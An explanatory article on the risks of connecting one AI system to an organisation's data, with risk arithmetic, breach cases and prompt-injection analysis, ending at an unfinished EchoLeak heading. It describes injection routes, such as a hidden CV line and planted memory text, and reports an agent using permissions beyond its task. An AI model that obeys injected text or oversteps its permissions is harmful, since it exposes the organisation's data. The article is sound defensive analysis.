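# When an AI system becomes an organisation's crown jewels: the risks of giving one system broad access

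## What does it mean for an AI system to become an organisation's crown jewels?

Companies, hospitals and public bodies have begun to connect AI systems to their mail, shared documents, program code, customer records, payroll and payments. A broad-access AI system is an assistant or agent that can read or act across many of these at once. An agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using the tools it is connected to. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop in which the model calls tools repeatedly on a person's behalf. For instance, a user who wants to know what happened at an event can have the agent search recent mail, summarise what it finds and save the summary to a file.

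Access makes such a system useful, since an assistant that cannot open the contracts cannot answer questions about them. The same access creates a new way for those contracts to be stolen, sabotaged or compromised by mistake. Some security specialists have therefore started to call these systems, or parts of them, "crown jewels", a term they used to reserve for databases and control rooms.

### Where the term comes from

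An organisation's crown jewels are the few assets whose loss, theft or corruption would do it the most harm. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, developed a method called Crown Jewels Analysis. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis for Industrial Control Systems* (2023) dates its practice to the late 2000s. In its guide for systems engineers, MITRE assumes that a strategy devoted entirely to keeping attackers out will usually fail, and that building every component to withstand every attack would cost too much. An organisation therefore has to choose what must keep working during an attack.

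An organisation identifies its crown jewels by working down from its objectives. Senior leaders name the objectives, managers list the tasks that each objective depends on, operators identify the information that each task needs, and technical staff trace that information to particular machines and software. For every link, they judge whether the upper item would fail, degrade, get by with a workaround or carry on as normal if the lower one failed. The analysts then model the failure of each asset in turn and trace its effects up to the objectives. In *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, a presentation of the method for healthcare organisations, Fitzpatrick (2021) defines a crown jewel as an asset whose failure, or failure to perform as intended, causes a major objective to fail. She notes that hospitals already know many of their crown jewels, but that the analysis also turns up little-used assets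 that prove critical.

The US government came to a similar idea after the federal chief information officer ordered a 30-day "Cybersecurity Sprint" in June 2015. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which led the sprint, told agencies to identify their "high value assets". The working definition in OMB's *Cybersecurity Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2015) was assets of particular interest to adversaries, including systems that hold sensitive controls or instructions and collections of data unique in size or content. OMB's *Management of Federal High Value Assets* (2016) put more emphasis on the consequences of a compromise. It also gave agencies criteria for ranking their assets, including how much information a system holds, how unique that information is, whether the system is a single point of failure, and its connections to high value assets elsewhere.

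*Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (Mulvaney, 2018) replaced that definition with three categories: information of high value to the government or its adversaries, systems an agency needs to perform its essential functions on time, and systems that keep the civilian government as a whole secure. *Secure High Value Assets*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, offers the first two categories, information value and mission need, to organisations of any kind.

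A company assistant often does poorly on the test of mission need. If it goes down for a day, most staff can go back to searching by hand, which MITRE's scheme counts as a workaround. Two other parts of the method make a better case for the label. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) counts a device as critical if its failure "to perform as intended" can make the mission fail, so a system that keeps running but does the wrong thing qualifies. MITRE also tells its engineers to "remember the supporting actors": any component with unmediated access to a crown jewel must itself be considered for crown jewel status. An assistant with direct access to payroll and the customer database fits that description closely. Being considered does not guarantee the status, however, and in The European's *A practical playbook for securing mission-critical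 information*, the head of the Information Security Forum, an industry body, warns that if a company treats everything as critical, then nothing is.

### The parts of one assistant

Whether an AI assistant counts as an organisation's crown jewels depends on what is inside it. Suppose an engineering firm runs one assistant for all its staff, and a sales manager types, "What delivery date did we promise this customer? Draft an apology for the delay."

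The software around the model first assembles a long text. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions in which the firm's developers set the assistant's tone, its preferred sources and what it should refuse. It adds whatever the assistant's memory holds about this user, perhaps that she handles the Scandinavian accounts. Then it searches an index of the firm's documents, which have been cut into short passages, and pastes in those closest in meaning to the question. (Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.) The model, a very large set of numbers fixed by training, turns this text into either an answer or a request to use a tool. To carry out a tool request, the software uses a connector, a link with its own credentials to one data store or service, in this case the order database. The software adds the result to the text, the model produces the draft,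 and the software logs the exchange.

Each of these parts holds something different, and a thief would want different parts from a saboteur.

| Part | What it holds | What a thief gains | What a saboteur gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | General abilities from training; traces of the firm's own data if the firm has trained it further | Little, if the firm rents the model from a supplier; the investment and perhaps some training data, if it does not | Changed behaviour for every user, though a supplier's model is hard to get at |
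| System prompt | Rules, preferred sources, refusals, sometimes internal procedures | A guide to how the system works and where its limits lie | A change to every answer, made by editing a page of text |
| Search index | Passages copied from the firm's documents | Much of the firm's written knowledge, already gathered in one place | False passages that the assistant presents as the firm's own record |
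| Connectors | Passwords, keys or tokens for other systems | Entry to those systems, possibly without going through the assistant at all | Payments, deletions or messages in the firm's name |
| Memory | Facts and preferences from earlier conversations | A profile of each user and their work | False facts or instructions that carry over into later conversations |
| Logs | Questions, answers and whatever users pasted in | A candid record of what people are working on | A way to hide what an attacker did |

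The logs are easy to forget because nobody sets out to build them as an archive. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) describes how the researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases belonging to Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair business, without passwords or encryption. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings from the company's customer-facing chatbots and voice agents, along with names, home addresses and repair details. The account does not mention any criminal finding the databases before Fowler did. Leaving a database open is an old mistake, but this one exposed far more data because the AI system recorded every interaction.

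Memory is a newer component, and less has been documented about it. Christodorescu and colleagues include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory among eleven case studies of attacks on agentic systems. The worry is that a sentence planted in memory can resurface a week later, when the user is asking about something else, whereas one planted in an ordinary conversation is gone when the conversation ends.

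### Data, keys and advice

One AI system can store valuable data in its index, memory and logs, hold keys to other systems through its connectors, and give advice that staff trust. The model generates the advice, but anyone who can edit the system prompt, the index or the memory can skew it.

The danger to the data an AI system stores is theft. How much a thief can take depends on how much the system has kept. A firm can therefore reduce the danger by deleting logs early or leaving sensitive folders out of the index, but it cannot get a copy back once someone has stolen it.

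When an AI system holds credentials, the danger is misuse, which depends little on how much data the system stores. An agent that keeps no records can still empty a mailbox or approve an invoice if its credentials allow it. The damage is limited to what its connectors can do. Withdrawing the credentials stops further misuse but does not recover money already paid out.

Someone who secretly alters an AI assistant can corrupt its advice without removing data or stopping it from working. The assistant might begin to recommend the wrong supplier or leave a risk out of its summaries. In a 2026 security test of Lilli, the consultancy McKinsey's assistant, the testers' software gained the power to rewrite system prompts. Wharton argues from this test that staff would keep trusting such a system without noticing the change. The harm depends on how many decisions rely on the assistant's answers. About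 a year after Lilli's firmwide launch in July 2023, McKinsey reported that 72 per cent of the firm was active on it and that staff entered more than 500,000 prompts a month. Those figures measure use, but McKinsey does not report how often consultants check an answer before acting on it, which would be more informative.

An AI system can have one of these roles without the others. A customer chatbot with years of transcripts and no connectors is mainly a store. An assistant that answers questions about a published staff handbook holds no confidential data and no credentials for other systems, but someone who altered it could mislead several hundred people about parental leave. A broad-access assistant combines all the roles. OMB's 2016 definition can cover all of them because it lists unauthorised disclosure, use and modification separately. A company that asks only what could leak overlooks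 unauthorised use and modification.

### Whose permissions does the assistant use?

A privilege is a permission to read, change or trigger something in a computer system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that computer scientists still treat as foundational, calls the entity to which a system grants privileges the "principal", and adds that the principal is therefore the unit of accountability. When a person asks an AI assistant to fetch something, the principal could be the person or the assistant, depending on a design choice that users seldom see. That choice determines what the assistant can access.

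Suppose a junior analyst asks the firm's assistant what the head of sales earns. The figure is in the payroll system, which the analyst is not allowed to open.

Under the first arrangement, the assistant has a service account, which is an identity with its own permissions that stay the same whoever is using the assistant. The human resources department wanted help with payroll questions, so an administrator gave that account permission to read payroll. The analyst's question reaches the payroll system as a request from the assistant, so the payroll system checks the assistant's permissions and returns the salary. Its records show that the assistant read the salary, and someone has to match them against the assistant's logs to find out who asked.

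The firm can add a line to the system prompt that forbids disclosing salaries to junior staff, but this replaces a check in the payroll system with an instruction that the model will probably follow. Christodorescu and colleagues make this point about models as guards in general, because an attacker can keep asking a model that correctly refuses 99 times in 100 until a request succeeds.

With delegated access, the assistant instead acts with the permissions of the person it is serving. It gives the payroll system a token that represents the analyst, and the payroll system checks the analyst's permissions and refuses the request. If the head of human resources makes the same request, the payroll system returns the figure.

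Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes the service-account version of the problem with source code instead of salaries. Developers who lack access to a repository can have the agent fetch its contents, and an outsider who takes over any developer's account can do the same without exploiting a software flaw. Goel recommends delegated tokens but acknowledges their drawbacks: the firm has to build and run the system that issues them, narrow permissions obstruct some work, and the agent loses some independence. For example, an agent that reconciles accounts overnight has no active user whose permissions it could borrow.

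Delegated access can still expose sensitive data through latent permissions, which people hold but do not use, often without knowing they have them. If someone in finance once saved a salary spreadsheet to a folder that all staff can open, the assistant may find it and give the analyst the figure, even though every permission check worked as designed. The program that builds the search index must also read all the documents, so delegated access holds only if the software checks each passage against the user's permissions before returning it.

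### Least privilege and the insider

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the usual reference for the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program should have only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage an error or an attack can do. The principle suits an assistant less well than a payroll program, because the payroll program's job stays the same from month to month, while nobody knows the assistant's task until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on one entry in a project tracker and then to summarise the same entry. The agent needs write access to a single box for the first task and no write access for the second. An administrator facing thousands of such requests a day would be tempted to grant every permission that any of them might need.

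An agent may also use permissions that its task doesn't require. In a small experiment, Goel gave an agent a task that required only reading and writing files, along with access to a general command line. The agent used the command line in four out of ten runs. Ten runs of one model in Goel's own set-up cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that it can happen without an attacker.

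A system's reach, which practitioners call its "blast radius", is everything that an attacker or a fault could read, change or destroy through it. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI model will read it, such as in an incoming email, that the model then follows as an instruction. It lets someone with no account at the firm steer a system that has one. An insider is someone trusted with legitimate access that can be turned against the organisation. People disagree about whether software can count as an insider.

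An organisation deciding how much to connect to an AI system therefore faces two questions. The first is whether giving one system broad access multiplies the organisation's exposure (the losses it could suffer and how likely they are), only adds to it, or reveals exposure that already existed. The second is whether to treat the system as a "privileged insider", the category security teams use for an administrator with access to the whole network.

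## Does connecting one AI system to everything multiply exposure?

Connecting one AI system to all of an organisation's data makes security incidents only slightly more frequent, but it can double the average yearly loss and makes losing everything at once a realistic possibility. A small calculation shows where these effects come from. Its figures were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and do not estimate any real organisation's risk.

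### Twenty data stores and one AI system

Suppose a firm keeps its data in twenty separate stores, such as payroll, customer records and contracts. Each store has a 1 per cent chance of a breach in any year, and each breach costs £1m. The stores are independent, so a breach of one doesn't make a breach of another more likely. The expected loss, or average loss per year, is 20 × 1% × £1m = £0.2m. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 per cent. The chance of losing all twenty stores in the same year is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

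Now the firm connects an AI system to all twenty stores. The system has its own 1 per cent yearly chance of compromise, and an attacker who compromises it takes the contents of every store. A store is safe only if nobody breaches either it or the AI system, so its yearly chance of loss is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 1.99 per cent. The expected loss across all twenty is about £0.398m. The chance of at least one incident rises only to 19.0 per cent, because the firm has gone from twenty things that can fail to twenty-one. But the chance of losing all twenty stores is now about 1 per cent.

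The change adds one incident in a hundred years, so a security team that judges its work by counting incidents would hardly notice it. The firm's insurer should, because the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average, grows from about £0.4m to about £2m. Losing £20m at once can also do more harm than losing £1m twenty times. A firm with £10m in reserve can pay for several single breaches over the years, but losing all twenty stores at once would bankrupt it.

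The near-doubling of the expected loss results from the choice of 1 per cent for the AI system. Take n stores, a loss of L for each, a yearly risk p of a direct breach of each store and a yearly risk q of a compromise of the AI system. Then:

expected loss = n × L × (p + q − pq)

The term pq keeps the formula from counting a store twice when both things happen. If q is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss rises by only a tenth, to about £0.22m. If q is 5 per cent, it rises to £1.19m. The AI system adds to exposure in this respect because each further store the firm connects adds roughly q × L, or £10,000 a year in the example.

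Nobody has a well-founded figure for q, but there is some reason to think it exceeds the risk of a single store. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Resilience Expert* reports on a talk at a vendor-sponsored event, where the analyst Greg Schulz pointed out how many things an AI assistant can depend on. The article lists the model, the company hosting it, cloud computing and networks, programming interfaces, connectors, identity services, credentials and internal knowledge sources. If each of those eight had a 0.2 per cent yearly chance of a compromise that exposed the whole system, q would be about 1.6 per cent.

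The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure is less reliable than the others because it depends entirely on the assumption that the stores are breached independently. Real data stores share administrators, login systems and backups. Suppose an attacker already has a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of taking over the administrator accounts that control all twenty stores. The AI system then raises the yearly chance of total loss from 0.5 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. This threefold increase is serious, but proportionally far smaller than a rise from almost zero. How much the AI system raises the chance of total loss therefore depends on how concentrated the firm's access already was.

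Another assumption in the example is that an attacker gets everything the AI system can reach. That is true of a service account with permission to read all twenty stores. Under delegated access, an attacker who takes over one user's session reaches only the stores that user can access, but an attacker who controls the software that handles every user's tokens may still reach all twenty.

### Four systems instead of one

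The firm could instead run four AI systems, each connected to five stores and each with an independent 1 per cent risk. Every store still faces one direct risk and one risk from an AI system, so the expected loss stays at £0.398m. But an attacker now has to compromise all four systems in the same year to take everything, and the chance of that is about one in a hundred million.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Chance of at least one incident | Chance of losing all twenty stores |
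|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | £0.2m | 18.2% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| One AI system that reaches all twenty stores | £0.398m | 19.0% | About 1% |
| Four AI systems that reach five stores each and fail independently | £0.398m | 21.4% | About 1 in 100 million |
| Four AI systems that all fail to the same attack | £0.398m | 19.0% | About 1% |

This protection makes medium-sized losses more frequent. The chance of losing at least five stores together rises from about 1 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. The firm swaps a 1-in-100 chance of losing £20m for a roughly 1-in-25 chance of losing at least £5m, which most firms would accept.

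The bottom row of the table shows what happens if the four systems share a weakness. If only a tenth of each system's 1 per cent risk comes from something that would bring down all four, the chance of total loss is about 0.1 per cent. That is a tenth of the risk with one AI system but 100,000 times the risk with four independent ones, so almost all the benefit of splitting depends on how independent the systems are.

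### Why copies of a model fail together

A firm that sets up four assistants may well rent the same model for all of them. A text that misleads one assistant then has a good chance of misleading the others, even though each has its own system prompt and connectors and the software usually adds some randomness when it picks words. This is because copies of a model that receive the same text calculate the same probabilities for what to write next. An attacker who finds such a text can send it to all four departments at once.

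*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting errors, summarises Kleinberg and Raghavan's 2021 theoretical version of this point. When several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them, and they lose the benefit of having several decision-makers. The errors of four assistants with different instructions would be somewhat less than perfectly correlated.

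Renting four different models helps less than one might expect. Software engineers met the same problem long before language models, when they tried to improve reliability by having separate teams write the same program independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this approach and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the task.

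Language models also tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain that five independent programs would have given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models built from the same components are more likely to produce correlated outputs. Switching suppliers does not remove the problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce.

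*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how alarming these results look depends partly on how often one expects independent models to agree. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If their successes were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 58 questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). But if 70 of the questions are easy and 30 are very hard, both models may answer every easy question correctly and every hard one incorrectly. They would then agree on all 100, even if they were built separately and neither influenced the other.

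That objection matters for explaining why models agree, but it is less reassuring to a firm with four assistants, because an attack that is hard for every model to resist defeats all four whatever the reason. The objection also suggests that buying from a second supplier may not solve the problem.

These studies measured ordinary mistakes, mostly in answering questions and writing programs, not resistance to attack. They give good reason to doubt that failures are independent, but they do not provide a value for the shared fraction in the example. A firm can make some progress by considering each cause of compromise separately. If each of the four assistants has its own credentials, someone who steals one set gains no access to the other three. Splitting access among copies of one model therefore protects well against stolen credentials, but poorly against an attack on the model's judgement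 or a breach at the company that hosts it, because either could reach all four.

Adding another model to monitor the assistants has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites findings that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself, and that errors across many pairs of models become more correlated as the models become more capable.

### Counting the routes for a leak

The number of ways data can leak grows by multiplication. To extract data through an AI system by prompt injection, an outsider needs the system to read something the outsider can write to, have access to something private, and have some means of sending it out.

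Suppose an assistant reads three inputs open to outsiders: incoming email, a customer support web form and calendar invitations. It can open ten private stores and send data out through four channels (email, customer chat, web requests and shared links). A malicious instruction could arrive through any input and make the assistant send the contents of any store out through any channel, so there are 3 × 10 × 4 = 120 routes. Adding a fifth channel would create 3 × 10 = 30 more routes, while adding an eleventh store instead would create 3 × 4 = 12. Ten single-purpose tools, each with one input, one store and one channel, would have ten routes in total.

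The person who approves the fifth channel probably sees a request for one convenient feature, such as posting meeting notes to a supplier's chat group, and the form doesn't mention the thirty routes. Goel's analysis of tool-using agents makes the similar point that review can miss such risks because tool calls that are each safe can be dangerous in combination. Goel's example is an agent that retrieves information, summarises it and communicates externally, which can together cause an unintended leak.

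One test in Goel's small experiment covered such combinations, using a software pipeline whose scripts leaked secrets. All ten runs without safeguards ended in unsafe behaviour. Because the experiment supplied the leaking scripts, this shows that the combination can lead to unsafe behaviour, but not how often it would in everyday use.

Having 120 routes does not make a leak 120 times as likely as having one, because all the routes pass through the same model and a defence that works on one may work on many. The multiplication also helps defenders, because removing one of the four channels closes 30 routes. An assistant with no outbound channel has no routes of this kind, however many stores it can read. Sabotage and fraud need a separate count, because an attacker can delete records or approve a false invoice without an outbound channel.

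### Records that are harmless apart

The worked example assumes that losing twenty stores costs twenty times as much as losing one. The aggregation problem is a reason to doubt this, because records that are harmless separately can become sensitive when someone combines them.

For instance, a chief executive's calendar might show two trips to Rotterdam, while the expenses system records a taxi to a competitor's head office and a law firm's invoice mentions advice on competition law. Dozens of staff may be able to open each record, and none of them looks secret. Together they suggest a takeover that the company has not announced.

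Twenty data stores form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three. An employee with access to two stores can combine only that pair, but an assistant that searches all twenty can combine any of them for whoever asks the right question. Part of this exposure existed before the assistant, because a patient employee with wide access could do the same work by hand. The assistant cuts that work from days to seconds, and the person asking no longer has to know where to look.

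Delegated access helps less here than it did with the analyst who asked about the head of sales's salary, because the user may have permission to read every passage the assistant finds. The sensitive item is the conclusion the assistant draws from them. It did not exist until the assistant wrote it, so no administrator has set a permission for it.

Someone can also assemble sensitive data gradually. Andreychenko (2026), in *The $4.99 Million Blind Spot*, gives a made-up example of an employee who requests part of a customer table for a report on customer retention. The request looks reasonable, but it is the employee's third that week, each with slightly different filters, and together the results cover 80 per cent of the database. Andreychenko uses the example to argue for central AI systems, because a system that handles every request could spot a pattern that separate checks would miss.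 The idea is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the article's accuracy figure of above 95 per cent comes from a different task, moderating chat messages on gaming and betting platforms.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Giving several agents narrow permissions doesn't limit the damage much if the agents can steer one another. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes that organisations should examine both what an agent can do directly and what it could bring about through other agents.

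Parisel's method starts by arranging a firm's resources in a tree. The whole firm is at the top, with divisions below it, then departments, units and individual resources. The method then measures how far apart two permissions are:

distance = sensitivity × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the level where the branches to the two resources meet, counting the top of the tree as 0. Sensitivity ranges from 1 to 2 and is that of the more sensitive resource. For highly sensitive resources, with a sensitivity of 1.75, two resources in different units of the finance department are 1.75 × 1/32 ≈ 0.055 apart, a finance resource and an engineering resource are about 0.219 apart, and resources in different divisions are 0.875 apart. An agent with permissions for two resources that are far apart therefore has access that spans a large part of the firm.

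One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis keeps only the links where the distance between the permissions involved meets a threshold the firm chooses. It then combines each agent's permissions with those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others, and finds the greatest distance between any two permissions in each combined set.

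Parisel applies this to an invented firm with ten agents and sets a limit of 0.5 for each. One agent can write audit evidence and read legal records in another division. Its score of 0.875 exceeds the limit on its own, much as a broad-access assistant's would.

Two pairs of agents stay within the limit but still fail the analysis. In one pair, an agent that handles wire transfers can also write to a queue that authorises software signing. Its partner reads that queue, and an approval there can give the partner access to a release file. In the other pair, an agent that requests a release writes the evidence its partner reads before deciding whether to approve it. A review that checks each permission separately could pass all four agents. An auditor would object to the same arrangement among human staff, because the person who asks for approval should not control what the approver sees.

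Parisel also shows how sensitivity can build up. If a folder is labelled moderately confidential and a file inside it is labelled moderately important to the accuracy of the firm's records, the method gives the file a combined label higher than either. This captures part of the aggregation problem, but it works only for labels that someone has assigned.

The paper is theoretical. Parisel invented the firm, chose the sensitivity values and limits, and did not test whether the method finds dangerous arrangements in real companies. A failed check is a reason to review an arrangement, not proof that data would flow through it. The distance measure also treats reading a resource the same as deleting it. The example still shows a weakness in the four-way split. If the assistants share a task queue or can message each other, an attacker who controls one may be able to steer the rest, and the one-in-a-hundred-million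 figure no longer applies.

### The case for one guarded system

The calculations so far treat the AI system only as an extra risk, but supporters of centralisation argue that it should also make each data store safer. If staff reach the firm's data only through one system, the firm has one place to record requests, one program to patch and one set of rules to enforce. Staff have less reason to keep copies of customer lists on their laptops, and many no longer need direct access to the databases.

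Andreychenko makes this case, claiming that "50 attack surfaces become 1" when engineers work through a single chat interface. At Andreychenko's company, Watchers, which is trying out the approach, staff give tasks to specialised agents in a shared chat. Colleagues can see what the agents do, and one or two designated reviewers must approve significant changes. The article is an opinion piece about its author's own company and offers no data on breaches, but the mechanism it describes is reasonable.

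In the worked example, suppose the firm guards its AI system well and gets that system's yearly risk down to 0.5 per cent. For the expected loss to return to £0.2m, each store's total risk must return to 1 per cent. To break even, centralising must therefore halve the risk of a direct breach of each store, from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent.

A firm that managed this would cut its chance of at least one incident in a year from 18.2 per cent to about 10 per cent. But it would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of losing everything, which no improvement in the separate stores can remove. Its average loss would stay the same, with more of it coming from one rare disaster.

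As a rule of thumb, each store's separate risk must fall by about as many percentage points as the AI system's own risk to offset it. If each store starts with a 1 per cent risk, an AI system with a 0.1 per cent risk would need to reduce that only to about 0.9 per cent, which seems achievable. An AI system with a 1 per cent risk would have to eliminate every direct breach. The case for a central system is therefore convincing only if it is much harder to compromise than the stores it connects to.

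The reduction in exposure also depends on the firm removing existing direct access to its systems. Andreychenko concedes that the approach does nothing if a chief technology officer can still log in to the live systems directly. Watchers keeps direct access only for emergencies. It is off by default, and two people must activate it. Many organisations would find that hard to copy. A company that adds an assistant but leaves its file shares, dashboards and database logins as they were takes on the AI system's risk and gets little of the promised reduction. If the assistant uses a search index, the company has also made another copy of its documents.

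### Earlier central systems

Organisations already centralise access through single sign-on, which lets staff reach many applications with one login. A firm using it can require a second proof of identity in one place and can shut out a departing employee by closing one account. But anyone who takes over the login service may be able to reach everything behind it.

Security authorities have generally judged the trade-off worthwhile. In its guidance for small and medium-sized businesses, CISA (2024) presents single sign-on as a way to improve security. It consulted software vendors, service providers and businesses, and found that adoption remains low despite the benefits.

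A count of breaches is stronger evidence than a recommendation. Liu, Huang and Lucas (2020), in *Centralized IT Decision Making and Cybersecurity Breaches*, counted breaches at 504 American universities and colleges over four years. Institutions that made their technology decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the association was stronger where the computer systems were more varied. This supports the claim that one authority can enforce rules more consistently than many. But central decision-making is different from central access, because a university can set one security policy for fifty systems that remain separate. The study also measured how often breaches happened, and the worked example suggests that frequency is a poor measure of the danger of one broad-access system.

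A breach at Okta, which sells single sign-on, tests both arguments. Okta's chief security officer reported that an attacker had access to files in its customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023 (Bradbury, 2023, *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*). The attacker used a service account that could view and update support cases. The password most likely leaked from an employee's personal Google account, where it had been saved after the employee signed in to that Google profile on a work laptop.

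The attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total. Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic and contained session tokens, which let their holder continue someone else's logged-in session. The attacker used the tokens to hijack five customers' sessions. Access to a support tool, which few people would have named as a crown jewel, had given the attacker a way into customers' own accounts.

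Okta had central logs, but its investigators missed the suspicious downloads for 14 days. They were looking at records of files opened through support cases, while the attacker had gone straight to a list of files, which produced a different kind of record. They found the downloads after BeyondTrust, one of the affected customers, gave them a suspicious internet address. Okta disabled the account 18 days after the first customer had reported a problem.

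Separation, by contrast, limited the harm. Bradbury (2023) reported in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* that the attack did not affect the main sign-on service, which was separate from the support system. Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident*, a later update, disclosed that the attacker had also downloaded the names and email addresses of all users of the support system. Customers in two high-security government environments were not affected because Okta ran a separate support system for them.

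The SolarWinds compromise came closer to the worst case. The company's Orion software monitors networks and manages the devices on them, so it needs wide access to customers' systems. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how Russia's foreign intelligence service inserted malicious code into Orion updates that customers could download from late March to early June 2020. The code lay dormant for about two weeks after installation, then began to gather information. A security firm first found evidence of the campaign that November.

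The SolarWinds attack is a large-scale example of identical copies failing together. Nearly 18,000 customers could have received a compromised update, though SolarWinds estimated that the attackers went on to compromise fewer than 100 of them. Nine US federal agencies were among the victims.

SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* gives several reasons for the gap. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran Orion on servers without internet access, which left the malicious code no outbound channel to its controllers. The attackers appear to have chosen only a small number of the remaining customers as targets.

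At both Okta and SolarWinds, investigators found much less harm than the attackers' access could have allowed. A firm that assumes it will lose everything whenever its AI system is compromised may therefore overestimate its expected loss. But at SolarWinds, the harm was limited in good part by the attackers' priorities. GAO notes that they were mainly interested in espionage and that their access would have allowed far more destructive operations. A criminal gang seeking ransoms might have gone after many more customers.

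SolarWinds responded by dividing its own central system. It began building its software in three separate environments with different credentials and comparing the results for signs of tampering, so an attacker would have to repeat the intrusion in three dissimilar places. This resembles the four-way split in the worked example, except that SolarWinds took steps to make the parts fail independently.

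## How can an outsider use the system's access?

The worked example assumed a single yearly chance that the AI system would be compromised, without specifying how. An outsider can manipulate the model into misusing its permissions, steal the system's credentials, or exploit an ordinary flaw in the software around the model. There is a documented case of each from 2025 or 2026. The cases differ in how much has been proved and in whether engineers can fully fix the weakness.

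### The confused deputy

Programs misused their permissions on other people's behalf long before language models existed. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and choose a file where it would save notes to help them find errors. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so it let the compiler write to any file in the compiler's own directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user entered the name of the billing file as the file for the notes, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permissions, not the user's.

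Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy, meaning that someone induces it to use its privileges for a person who lacks them. Hardy points out that the code for saving the notes was correct when written and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler a wider permission. To spot the danger, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The underlying problem was that the compiler had some authority from its user and some from Tymshare, but no way to specify which to use. The assistant whose service account lets the junior analyst learn a salary is also a confused deputy.

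Hardy's solution to Tymshare's problem is for users to give the compiler a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no capability for it, so they can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

### Why a language model resists the same repair

David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, argues that language models may never allow such a clean solution. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, sets out this argument and compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack.

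SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a command into an input field, such as a search box, and a badly written program passes it to the database as part of its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model has no equivalent separation. The software joins everything it gives the model, from the system prompt to the retrieved passages, into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. If a candidate hides a line in a CV asking for approval, the model processes that line in the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

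Developers can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data, training the model to prioritise its developers' instructions, or filtering for suspicious content. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not make one. Language models are therefore "inherently confusable" deputies, and organisations should plan for a risk that no product will remove. If a system has tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct control of them. If an organisation could not tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

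This argument is about current models and doesn't rule out a future one that keeps instructions and data apart. David C's wording is suitably cautious on this point. But a firm choosing an assistant now has to choose among models that lack the separation. The history of SQL injection isn't encouraging either. Programmers can properly fix that problem, which came to light in the 1990s, but attacks didn't peak until around 2010 because so many websites had not protected themselves.

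### Private data, outside text and a way out

The previous section counted leak routes by multiplying inputs open to outsiders, private stores and outbound channels. Willison (2025), a software developer who also coined "prompt injection", gave this combination its popular name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* and warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three.

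Each ingredient is an ordinary feature, and a single connector can supply all of them. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a service where programmers store and discuss code. It could read public comments that anyone might have written, read private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders could see. A mail connector that can read and send messages also supplies all three ingredients.

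Willison lists leaks of this kind that researchers had reported in more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google's Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors fixed almost all promptly, usually by closing the outbound channel. Such a fix protects customers from that particular attack but leaves the model as easy to manipulate as before. It also requires one vendor to control the whole product. When a firm combines a mail connector from one supplier with a document store from another, neither supplier can fix the combination.

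### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

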